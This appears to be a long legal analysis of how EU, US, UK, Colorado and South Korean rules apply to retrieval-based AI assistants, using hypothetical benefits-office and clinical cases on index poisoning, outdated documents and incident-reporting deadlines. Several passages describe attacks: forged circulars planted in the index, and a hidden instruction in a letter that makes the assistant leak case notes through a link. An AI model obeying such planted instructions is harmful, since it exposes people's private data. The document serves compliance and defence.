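An office that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the company first, then any importer or distributor and the authority. In its draft, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the company does not answer within 24 hours, the office takes over the company's reporting duties.

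It is unclear whose knowledge starts the 15-day reporting period. Article 73(2) counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, while the draft mentions only the provider. The reference to the deployer may apply only when the deployer reports in the provider's place. But a provider that learns of an incident ten days after the deployer did would be wise to assume that it has five days left.

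After receiving a report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Neither Article 72 nor Article 73 requires anyone to tell the people who were harmed.

### Cleaning the index without destroying evidence

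After a serious incident, Article 73(6) bars the company from carrying out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, until it has informed the authorities. This restricts an office's ability to delete a forged circular as soon as it finds one, even though the circular could produce another wrong answer within minutes.

Read literally, the restriction covers alterations made during an investigation, whereas removing a forgery to protect applicants is a correction. Article 20 requires immediate correction of a system that breaches the Act. The draft defines alterations more broadly, as any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment, including software updates, changes to settings or log files, and overwriting data that investigators need. Deleting a passage could also count, even if the passage is legally input data.

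The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Article 73(6) requires the company to inform the authorities but does not make it wait for permission. The company and the office can take these steps within hours:

1. The office stops using the assistant, or at least stops using it for questions about income limits.
2. The company copies the index, source files, logs, settings and model versions, and stores a hash of each copy.
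3. It suspends scheduled index updates and the automatic deletion of old logs.
4. It tells the authority what has happened and what it is about to change, in an incomplete first report if necessary.
5. It quarantines the forged passage and restores the service.

Suspending updates matters because an automatic update on Saturday could overwrite the evidence. Even with updates suspended, the company can no longer reproduce the answer exactly if another firm hosts the language model and replaces it the following week, but it can still show what the prompt contained.

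The following three events take place in 2028 and involve a version of the assistant that the company first sold after the high-risk rules began to apply.

### A planted passage found before use

On Tuesday morning, a routine comparison with the ministry's register reveals a forged circular that entered the index on Monday evening. The log shows that the system has not retrieved it for any question.

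Article 73 does not require a report, because the forgery harmed nobody. The European Commission's draft confirms that the Act does not require incidents to be reported unless they are serious. The office should still tell the company, since Article 26(5) requires it to pass on relevant findings. The company should record the event in its monitoring data.

Whether the company must tell the authority depends mainly on how the forgery got in. If an attacker guessed one employee's weak password, the office can change it and tighten its own controls. If the assistant accepts unchecked files from a shared folder in every city, the company has reason to doubt that the assistant is as resilient as Article 15 requires. It must then correct the design and inform its other customers. If the weakness also creates an unacceptable risk to applicants, the company must inform the authority immediately.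 The Act does not define when the risk is unacceptable if the attack failed, but a company that found similar forgeries in several cities would struggle to argue that the risk was acceptable.

The conclusion that no report is due also holds only if the log records every retrieved passage, not just the cited ones.

### An outdated limit and 300 refused households

The income limit for a two-person household rises from €1,900 to €2,100 on 1 January, but the new circular never reaches the index. On 9 March, the office learns from an appeal that the assistant quoted the old limit. On 16 March, a search of the logs shows that the assistant used the old circular in hundreds of cases. By 23 March, staff have recalculated the claims and found that the office wrongly refused 300 households.

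The assistant clearly contributed to the refusals. The company might argue that the office caused them by failing to upload the circular, but a missed upload is hardly an unexpected error, so the draft's exclusion probably doesn't help the company. If the company was responsible for loading circulars, the argument fails.

It is much less clear that the refusals are one of the four harms. The draft's criteria for property damage include whether an object is still usable and whether the damage exceeds 5% of its purchase price, which make little sense for a missed payment. The draft also mentions effects on people's livelihoods, but only those resulting from property loss or damage. Serious harm to one person's health would count, for instance if an applicant needed hospital treatment because they lost their home. Staff should look for such cases when they recalculate the claims.

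The remaining possible ground for reporting is an infringement of fundamental rights. The Charter recognises a right to housing assistance, but it binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, and a city that pays housing aid under national law may not be doing so. Someone would have to identify an obligation under EU law that the refusals infringed. That obligation might come from the AI Act itself, whose stated aims include protecting fundamental rights, if the outdated index breached the accuracy requirement or the office's duty to use relevant input data. The draft does not discuss this possibility or specify whether 300 households are "large scale". Its examples mostly concern discrimination, so the case for reporting would be much stronger if the error mainly affected people of one nationality.

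If the refusals are a serious incident, the office must inform the company and the authority within 24 hours of identifying it, and the company must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The company's deadline is 24 March if awareness began with the appeal, 31 March if it began with the log search, and 7 April if it began with the final count. 31 March seems the most defensible date, because one wrong refusal is not a large-scale infringement. The company has no reason to wait for the exact number, because an incomplete report is enough.

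The company may hesitate to report the problem, since rejected applicants could use the report against it. But both the company and the office may have to tell the authority anyway, because an assistant that can wrongly deny families housing aid for more than two months arguably presents a reportable risk under Article 79(1). The refused households also have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of the assistant's role in the decision. They should already know that the assistant was involved, because Article 26(11) requires the office to tell applicants that it uses such a system in deciding their claims.

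### A leak of case notes

A hidden instruction in an applicant's letter makes the assistant put details from other files into a web link. Several caseworkers click it, and notes on 60 people, some with medical details, reach an outside server.

The leak fits the wording of the Act better than the wrong refusals do, because EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. If the company or the office failed to secure the notes as that law requires, the leak involved an infringement. But a successful attack doesn't prove that the security was inadequate, and the draft's large-scale test makes it uncertain whether a leak of 60 people's notes must be reported. The test does not apply to harm to health, so the leak of a single note would have to be reported if the note contained the address of a women's shelter and a violent partner used it to find and seriously injure an applicant.

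The company should send the market surveillance authority a report within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody dies, even if the report is incomplete. The office has to inform the company and the authority as soon as it identifies the leak as a serious incident. Data protection law sets a shorter deadline and requires a report to a different authority. The European Commission left the overlap between the two regimes for later guidance, so neither the company nor the office should assume that one report replaces the other.

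Article 73 might not apply if a thief bypassed the assistant and copied the same notes from an unprotected vector database, even though the same people's data would have been stolen. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and the assistant would have performed normally. A lawyer could argue that the database is part of the AI system and that the draft's description is too narrow.

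## What do EU cybersecurity and data protection rules require?

Article 73 of the AI Act may not require a report if a thief copies case notes directly from the vector database, but other EU rules cover such a theft, some with much shorter reporting deadlines. Article 15 of the AI Act sets security requirements for high-risk systems, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) for software products, and NIS2 and DORA for organisations in certain sectors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data in all of these settings.

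### Where index poisoning fits in Article 15

Article 15 will apply to the benefits assistant from 2 December 2027. Paragraph 5, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, begins with a general duty. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The paragraph then lists attacks that the provider's technical measures must address where appropriate:

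- manipulation of the training data set, which the Act calls data poisoning
- manipulation of pre-trained components used in training
- inputs designed to make the AI model commit a mistake
- confidentiality attacks and model flaws

A forged circular in the index is not on this list. The Act applies the term "data poisoning" to training data, and retrieved passages don't train the model. A company that licenses a finished language model and connects it to an index may have no training data of its own to protect.

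The forgery could instead count as a manipulated input. A retrieved passage fits the Act's definition of input data, and the attacker wrote it to change the answer. However, the attack listed in the Act must cause the *model* to make a mistake. A model that repeats €1,900 from a forged circular has arguably processed its prompt correctly, and the mistake is in the document. This objection is weaker for an instruction hidden in an applicant's letter, because a model that follows a document's instructions instead of its user's is malfunctioning.

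The general duty avoids this problem because it covers any change to the system's outputs. But it applies only if the attacker is an unauthorised third party, which may exclude an employee with permission to edit the circulars folder. The attacker must also exploit a vulnerability of the system. If someone guessed the password to the office's folder, the company could argue that the weakness was the office's. That argument is much less convincing if the assistant indexes every file in the folder without checking its origin.

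| Event | Closest rule | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider plants a forged circular | General duty, Article 15(5) | Whether the weakness was in the assistant or in the office's folder |
| A letter contains a hidden instruction | Manipulated input, Article 15(5) | Which measures are appropriate, as no filter is reliable |
| An employee with write access falsifies a circular | Resilience to errors and faults, Article 15(4) | Whether deliberate falsification is an "error" |
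| Nobody uploads the new circular | Accuracy, Article 15(1), and resilience to errors, Article 15(4) | Whether the company or the office had to prevent it |

The general duty is the safer basis for covering a forged circular, because the list of attacks only gives examples of what security measures must cover. If a forged circular counts as a listed attack, the company needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, or a reason why one of these is not appropriate. Under the general duty alone, a company that checks uploads but cannot trace a planted passage could argue that the checks are enough. Documenting all five kinds of measure for the index would be prudent, because it would satisfy either reading.

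Articles 13 and 17 also affect the index. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity the company tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower it. An unguarded source folder is one such circumstance. Article 17 requires written procedures for managing data, but only for operations before release and for the purpose of release. Read literally, this leaves out every later index update, so the company would have to cover updates through the risk management and monitoring procedures that the article also requires.

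### Answers that return to the index

When caseworkers file notes that the assistant drafted, a wrong limit in those notes can enter the index and support another wrong answer. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers to eliminate the risk of such feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. This duty applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release.

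The benefits assistant probably doesn't learn in this sense, because its model's parameters stay fixed. A lawyer could reply that the filed notes fit the clause's description, since they are outputs that become inputs, and that they change the assistant's behaviour. But by that reasoning, almost any software with a growing database would "learn". Still, a company that relies on the exemption in Article 43(4) for planned changes to systems that continue to learn will struggle to deny that the feedback clause applies too.

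The company has a duty even on the narrower reading, because Article 15(4) also requires resilience to errors that arise from the system's interaction with people. The remedy takes little extra work. The software should search only official documents for rules anyway, to keep out false claims in letters, and this restriction also excludes the notes that the assistant drafted.

### A draft standard that mentions retrieval

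Article 15 requires "appropriate" security without defining the term, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. These standards are voluntary, but if a company follows one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

The cybersecurity standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from two European standards bodies, goes further than the Act on poisoning. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of the data used to train a model, but also includes poisoning of data used during retrieval. This definition is inconsistent, since retrieved text isn't used for training. The draft's statement of scope also repeats the Act's narrower wording. The addition still matters because it would bring the retrieval index under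 the draft's requirements for poisoning tests and its chapter on data poisoning, which groups measures under the Act's five tasks.

The draft treats indirect prompt injection separately and mentions documents, web content and retrieved information as its sources. It is less helpful on leaks because its examples of confidentiality attacks involve training data, model parameters and hidden prompts, but not documents in an index, although the list is open-ended. The draft leaves conventional security problems, such as an unprotected vector database, to other standards.

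National bodies collected comments on the draft. The German enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). No result seems to be public as of early December. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had decided to skip the final vote when an enquiry is positive and leave comments for the next version, so the first published standard could keep the awkward definition. Until then the draft has no legal force, but it is the best available guide to what an authority might later expect.

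### ETSI and OWASP

ETSI, another European standards body, has already finished a standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack on training data and has no separate rules for an index. Several of its general provisions suit one anyway:

- Developers, operators and data custodians must keep an inventory of their assets, with tools to authenticate them and control versions.
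- Operators must log system and user actions.
- Operators should analyse those logs for drift and poisoning.
- Operators should be able to restore a known good state.

The last two are recommendations, so an office could follow the standard and still be unable to undo a poisoning attack. The standard's most useful idea for RAG is the data custodian, whoever controls permissions and integrity for data that a system needs to function. The benefits office would be the custodian of its case notes. The requirement to document the source of data and when it was obtained covers only training data, although those details are just as useful for tracing a forged circular.

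National bodies had to adopt ETSI's standard by 30 September 2026, which makes it a national standard but not a law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports. Complying with it therefore creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15, though a city can bind its supplier to the standard by writing it into the contract.

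OWASP, a non-profit community of security specialists, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that data and model poisoning ranks fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. Eric (2026) explains in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a blog post on contaminated knowledge bases, that the poisoning entry covers the collection, processing and storage of data as well as training. A forged circular would fit under poisoning, while manipulated similarity scores or missing separation between customers belong under vector and embedding weaknesses.

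The security company Invicti notes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the scope of the ninth entry has not changed since 2025. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* should therefore still be a good guide. It recommends an index that enforces each user's permissions, checks on sources before indexing, regular audits for hidden text and poisoning, and retrieval logs that nobody can alter. The logging recommendation is more specific than Article 12 of the AI Act, which does not mention retrieval.

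The rankings are a poor guide to the risks of a particular system. A vote among practitioners makes up three quarters of the score, and 7,714 recorded incidents make up the rest. Incident data alone would have dropped prompt injection from first place to outside the top ten. According to Invicti, the list attributes this to better defences, which may be right, although attacks that leave few traces would also be rare in public databases. Many of the applications people voted on have no index, so ninth place does not mean that index security is a minor concern for a benefits office.

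OWASP's list is not legally binding, but it can matter in a dispute. The GDPR requires security measures that take account of the state of the art, and a company that ignored a well-known public list would have trouble showing that its measures met this requirement.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers software and hardware that companies sell in the EU, so whether it covers the assistant depends on how the company delivers it.

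| How the office gets the assistant | Covered by the CRA? |
|---|---|
| Software on the office's own servers | Yes |
| A desktop program that needs an index on the company's servers | Yes, including the company's servers to the extent that the program depends on them |
| A website that caseworkers open in a browser | Normally no |
| Software the office wrote for its own use | No, because nobody has placed it on the market |

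The second row depends on the CRA's concept of remote data processing. This means processing at a distance that the product needs to perform one of its functions, using software that the manufacturer designed itself or had others design under its responsibility. The company's hosted index would meet this test. A general language model that another firm develops and hosts probably would not, even though the assistant can't answer without it. The company would then have to assess that model as an outside dependency.

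On 27 July 2026, the European Commission announced non-binding guidance on implementing the Cyber Resilience Act (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance covers remote processing, open-source software, reporting and other subjects, and includes 67 practical examples.

The CRA's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, and one of them fits index poisoning better than anything in Article 15. Annex I requires a product to protect the integrity of stored data, "personal or other", against changes that the user has not authorised, and to report corruption. A circular in the index is stored data, so this duty covers it whether or not it was used to train a model. The duty fits an applicant's letter with hidden text less well, because a caseworker authorised adding that file. The same annex also requires the product to record relevant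 activity, including access to data and changes to it.

Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system that is also a product under the CRA counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the CRA's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Article 12 doesn't cover accuracy and robustness, so an index full of expired circulars would still be a problem. It also doesn't apply to a company that offers the assistant only as a website. Article 15 takes effect on 2 December 2027, nine days before the CRA's main duties, so a company that plans to rely on Article 12 should be ready for both laws by that date.

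### What manufacturers have had to report since September

The CRA's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products sold earlier. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, described these duties as "aimed elsewhere", not at the AI risks that had risen on OWASP's list. This is largely true because the duties concern faults in a product, and a RAG system can go wrong through its documents even when the software works as designed.

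A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. It must also report any severe incident that affects the product's security, such as one that harms or could harm the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. The manufacturer must send these reports to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

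If an attacker uses a flaw in the assistant's upload page to add forged circulars without logging in, the company clearly has to report it. A demonstration by researchers, such as EchoLeak, would not require a report on its own, because no malicious actor used the flaw. It is less clear whether the company must report forged circulars added with a stolen password. The attacker exploited no flaw in the assistant, but the forgery may have affected the assistant's ability to protect important data, which would make it a severe incident.

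The CRA's definition of a vulnerability includes any weakness or susceptibility that an attacker can exploit, which appears to cover an assistant's susceptibility to hidden instructions. The company could argue that this is not a flaw in its product because it is partly a general property of language models, but the company chose to put outside text into the prompt. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The company can therefore close its report without solving prompt injection in general, for instance by removing links from the assistant's answers.

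### When NIS2 or DORA applies instead

NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of organisations in important sectors, and each member state implements it through national law. It covers many of the online services that the CRA does not. A company that runs the assistant as a website will often count as a cloud provider, and NIS2 generally covers cloud providers with at least 50 staff, along with some smaller ones with high turnover. It also covers central government bodies, but it covers a city only if national law extends the rules to local authorities. The software company may therefore have duties under NIS2 even if the benefits office has none.

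Covered organisations must report significant incidents. Under the Commission's 2024 implementing rules, an incident at a cloud provider is significant if a suspected malicious action compromises the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data in the service. A provider could therefore have to report a forged circular in an index it hosts, even if somebody finds it before the assistant retrieves it. Article 73 of the AI Act would not require a report in that case. The provider might argue that a file uploaded with the office's stolen password did not compromise its service, and the rules don't settle that point.

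DORA, a regulation on digital resilience that has applied since January 2025, replaces NIS2's security and reporting rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. It does not replace the GDPR or the AI Act. If a bank used a similar assistant to assess loan applications, it would have to report major incidents to its financial supervisor. Its contract with the software company would also have to require the company to help during an incident.

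### Personal data in the index

Under the GDPR, the benefits office is the controller, because it decides why and how to use applicants' data. If the company hosts the index, it is the office's processor and handles the data on the office's instructions.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This rule is stricter than Article 26(4) of the AI Act, which does not mention accuracy, but it covers only information about people. An expired circular contains none, so the rule doesn't apply to the circular. It may apply to the answer, since "this applicant is above the limit" is a statement about a person, and the office must correct that statement if it is wrong.

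Accuracy also depends on the purpose of a record. A note that an applicant reported an income of €1,800 in March remains an accurate record of what they said, even if their real income was €2,300. But if the assistant later presents the €1,800 as a fact, its answer is inaccurate. Labelling such passages as the applicant's own statements therefore helps with data protection as well as with defending against poisoning.

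Germany's data protection authorities published joint guidance on RAG in October 2025. They accept that retrieval can make answers more accurate and easier to trace, but point out that it does not make an unlawfully trained language model lawful. Operators have to assess each system individually, including how they will handle requests to correct or erase data.

An applicant who asks for erasure should normally get a response within one month. The office can refuse to erase data it still needs for its public duties, so it will keep most current case files. Once that need ends, the office must delete the data from both the case file and the index, including the embeddings.

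The timing of index updates also matters here. In a small test, Eric revoked a refund policy at its source, but all five searches made before the next rebuild still retrieved it. This was inevitable because the search read only the indexed copy. A weekly rebuild would usually meet the one-month limit for erasure. But the GDPR requires corrections without undue delay, and a week may be too long if caseworkers are deciding the applicant's claim in the meantime.

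The GDPR also requires security appropriate to the risk. It defines a data breach as a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Stealing case notes from an open vector database is a breach whether or not the assistant was involved, and so is secretly changing an income figure in a note. Planting a forged circular is usually not a breach, because it alters no personal data.

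### Six clocks for one incident

The time limits below run from when the responsible organisation becomes aware of the event, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Rule and event | Who reports, and to whom | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: serious incident | Provider to the market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | Complete report, if the first was incomplete |
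| CRA: actively exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer to the national response team and ENISA | 24 hours | Fuller report within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available |
| CRA: severe incident | Manufacturer to the national response team and ENISA | 24 hours | Fuller report within 72 hours; final report one month after that |
| NIS2: significant incident | Covered organisation to the national response team or authority | 24 hours | Fuller report within 72 hours; final report one month after that |
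| DORA: major incident | Financial firm to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Second report 72 hours after the first; final report one month after the second |
| GDPR: data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller to the data protection authority | 72 hours | Missing details as they become available |

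Suppose that in 2028 an attacker uses a hidden instruction and a flaw in the assistant's link filter to steal notes on 60 applicants. Some of the notes contain medical details. The office runs the assistant on its own servers. The company learns of the theft at 9:00 on Monday and tells the office at 15:00.

The company's first CRA report is due on Tuesday at 9:00 and the fuller one on Thursday at 9:00. The office has until Thursday at 15:00 to notify the data protection authority. It must also tell the 60 applicants without undue delay, because a leak of medical details is likely to put them at high risk. If the theft is a serious incident under the AI Act, the company must report it by the Tuesday two weeks after the first CRA deadline. If the company offered the assistant only as a website and were large enough, NIS2 would normally apply instead of the CRA, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour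 limits.

A forged circular planted with a stolen password could lead to many more wrong decisions, yet it might not trigger any of these reporting deadlines. The GDPR probably doesn't apply, the CRA applies only if the forgery counts as a severe incident, and whether Article 73 applies depends on the harm to applicants. The office's contract with the company should therefore require each to tell the other about any unauthorised change to the index within 24 hours.

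Duplicate reports are hard to avoid, but the AI Act reduces them for some providers. Under Article 73, providers of systems listed in Annex III who already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would let organisations file several of the other reports through a single portal and extend the GDPR's time limit from 72 to 96 hours. The table shows the limits without those changes.

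## What do rules outside the European Union require?

Outside the EU, a forged or outdated document in an index may fall under strict product law, a consumer law or only voluntary guidance, depending on the country and what the assistant is for.

| Rules | Binding? | Watch the system after release? | Secure the index? | Report failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Yes, if the assistant is a device | Partly | Yes, under general device security rules | Yes, including some faults that harmed nobody |
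| Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute | Mostly not | Describes the problems but sets no method | Through general security controls | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Consumers get explanations instead |
| UK code of practice | No | Recommended | Yes, in general terms | To users, not to an authority |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Since 22 January 2026 | Through a risk management plan, for high-impact systems | No specific rule | Incident duties only for the largest models |

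### When a clinical assistant counts as a medical device

Suppose a company sells US hospitals an assistant that retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and recommends antibiotic doses for individual patients. The company updates the index once a month.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). One of the four conditions for exemption is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

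RAG seems well suited to this condition because it cites its sources. The citations could help exempt the assistant without protecting anyone from a bad index, because a citation to an expired or forged guideline looks as good as a citation to a valid one. Exempt software does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after release, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

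This exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a version for patients could not use it. How the FDA would treat an index in practice is untested. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### A change plan for monthly updates

If the antibiotic assistant is a medical device, the company generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Correcting a typing error in a guideline would need only an internal record. Changing a dose might need a new application, and filing one every month would be impractical.

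Section 515C of the US device law, which Congress added in December 2022, offers a way around this. The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the company can then make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan have three parts. For the monthly update, they might look like this:

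1. **Description of modifications:** the company may add, replace and withdraw guidelines from 12 named publishers, but only on antibiotics for adults.
2. **Modification protocol:** before each release, the company asks 300 newly drawn dosing questions, and pharmacists check the answers. If any dose is wrong, the old index stays in use.
3. **Impact assessment:** doctors get current doses, but the assistant might retrieve an old guideline beside its replacement or misread a table. The company filters passages by validity date and has a person check every converted table.

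If the pass mark is no errors in 300 questions, an update that passes probably has an error rate below 1%, at 95% confidence. But an assistant that gets one dose in a thousand wrong would pass just 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), so about three of the year's twelve updates would fail by chance. Allowing one error would reduce this failure rate from 26% to 4%, but an assistant with a 1% error rate would then pass 20% of the time instead of 5%.

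Keeping the old index after a failed test isn't always safe either. If the update would have removed a dose that damages patients' kidneys, doctors would keep seeing that dose. The plan should therefore include a quick way to block a single passage while the company investigates the failed test.

Releasing the update despite a failed test would deviate from the plan. The FDA warns that a deviation would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, which can lead to seizure or an injunction. This warning appears in non-binding guidance but is based on binding law.

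A change plan is less certain to suit an index. The FDA wrote its guidance mainly for changes to AI models, and adding a new guideline to the index does not change the model. However, Section 515C covers changes to devices in general, so it does not seem to rule out a plan for changes to the indexed documents.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper lists "retrieval strategies" among the components whose changes can alter a device. A retrieval strategy is how the system searches, which isn't quite the same as the documents it finds. The options for controlling changes range from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorisation in advance, and a monthly update could fall almost anywhere in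 that range.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled answers. This would suit RAG, because tests before release cannot cover guidelines published later. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the current quality rules require new verification when a manufacturer changes the design, whereas generative AI can drift without such a change. Lenz thinks that the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers, and that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this trade-off in the past.

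The FDA says its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in 2019 and its final guidance on change plans in December 2024.

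### Device security and near misses

Section 524B of US device law also sets security rules for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A manufacturer that applies to market such a device must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, and must give reasonable assurance that the device "and related systems" are secure. A hosted guideline index would very likely count as a related system. The section does not mention poisoned data, but it also does not limit the duty to training data, so it avoids one difficulty with Article 15 of the EU AI Act.

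The reporting rules for devices go further than Article 73 of the AI Act by covering some malfunctions that harmed nobody. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer usually has 30 calendar days to report after becoming aware of the event, but only five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

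Suppose the assistant recommends an outdated dose for a patient with kidney failure, and a pharmacist notices before anyone gives the drug. Article 73 would not require a report, because nobody was harmed. Under the US rules, the company probably has to report the error if the dose could have killed or seriously injured the patient. Those rules count any failure to perform as intended as a malfunction, and the company intended the assistant to use current guidelines.

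US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device within ten working days, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. The company may therefore never hear of the pharmacist's discovery unless its contract requires the hospital to pass it on.

### NIST guidance and Colorado's new law

Far fewer federal rules apply to an assistant that is not a medical device. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that companies generally don't have to follow. In March 2026, it published *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a study of what makes monitoring difficult, based on three workshops with practitioners and a literature review. The study describes gaps and open questions, and quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. It doesn't provide sample sizes or alarm thresholds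 that a company could use.

RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists the report's six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A single bad guideline can cause problems in several of them. A wrong dose is a failure of functionality, a forged source is a security problem, and a doctor's habit of accepting cited answers is a human factor. If a separate team monitors each category, each may see too little to connect the three problems.

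For security, NIST's general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, is more directly useful than its work on monitoring. One control, SI-7, requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information. Checking each guideline against a stored hash would be one way to do this. Federal agencies must choose their controls from this catalogue, so a hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs could have to protect its index this way. A private hospital could treat the control as advice. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI systems, including generative assistants.

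Colorado has moved away from rules on how companies manage AI. The state repealed its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it was due to take effect on 30 June, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the state's attorney general must adopt rules on disclosure by the same date.

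Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that the law replaces internal governance requirements with transparency and consumer rights, much like US law on credit reports.

The law therefore matters for an index mostly after a bad decision. If a lender's assistant retrieves an expired credit policy and the lender refuses a loan, the lender must explain the refusal to the applicant. Without a log of the retrieved passages, the lender might base that explanation on the current policy, which the assistant did not retrieve.

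Goodwin notes that developers and deployers cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, so a developer could not escape such a claim by making the lender responsible for the index. Goodwin also expects businesses to use governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care, so voluntary guidance could have some influence in a dispute.

### The UK code

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to follow the code and "should" for recommendations. The ETSI standard is based on this code and shares its main gap, a definition of data poisoning that covers only training data.

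A similar gap affects the code's rule on checking data. Organisations shall check and clean data "when designing the model" and again when they revise the model in response to feedback or continuous learning. Read literally, the rule does not cover a guideline added to the index a year later. Other provisions do cover it, including rules on version control and data custodians that are much the same as those in the ETSI standard.

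Like the ETSI standard, the code mostly recommends monitoring rather than requiring it, so an organisation could comply without anyone reading its logs. However, the code does require developers and operators to create, test and maintain plans for incident management and recovery.

The code also recommends treating a major system update as a new version of a model, with new security tests, but it does not define "major". A new embedding model or a first connection to patients' emails would probably count, while a monthly batch of guidelines from the usual publishers probably wouldn't. A cautious company could set its own threshold based on what an update makes possible. Letting people write to the index who could not before would then always require new tests, however few passages they add.

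Although the code does not require a report to any authority, UK data protection law still requires one for a leak of patient records, generally within 72 hours. Medical devices also have their own rules on reporting harm.

### South Korea's duties for high-impact systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the duties into transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and governance for high-impact systems in sensitive fields. Those fields include healthcare and public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for public services. Such decisions would probably include those involving the benefits assistant.

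Under Article 34, an operator of a high-impact system must run a risk management plan, protect users, have people supervise the system and document the steps it took to make the system safe. The list does not specifically mention an index. Its general wording may still cover forged or expired guidelines, because a risk management plan that ignored them would be a poor one.

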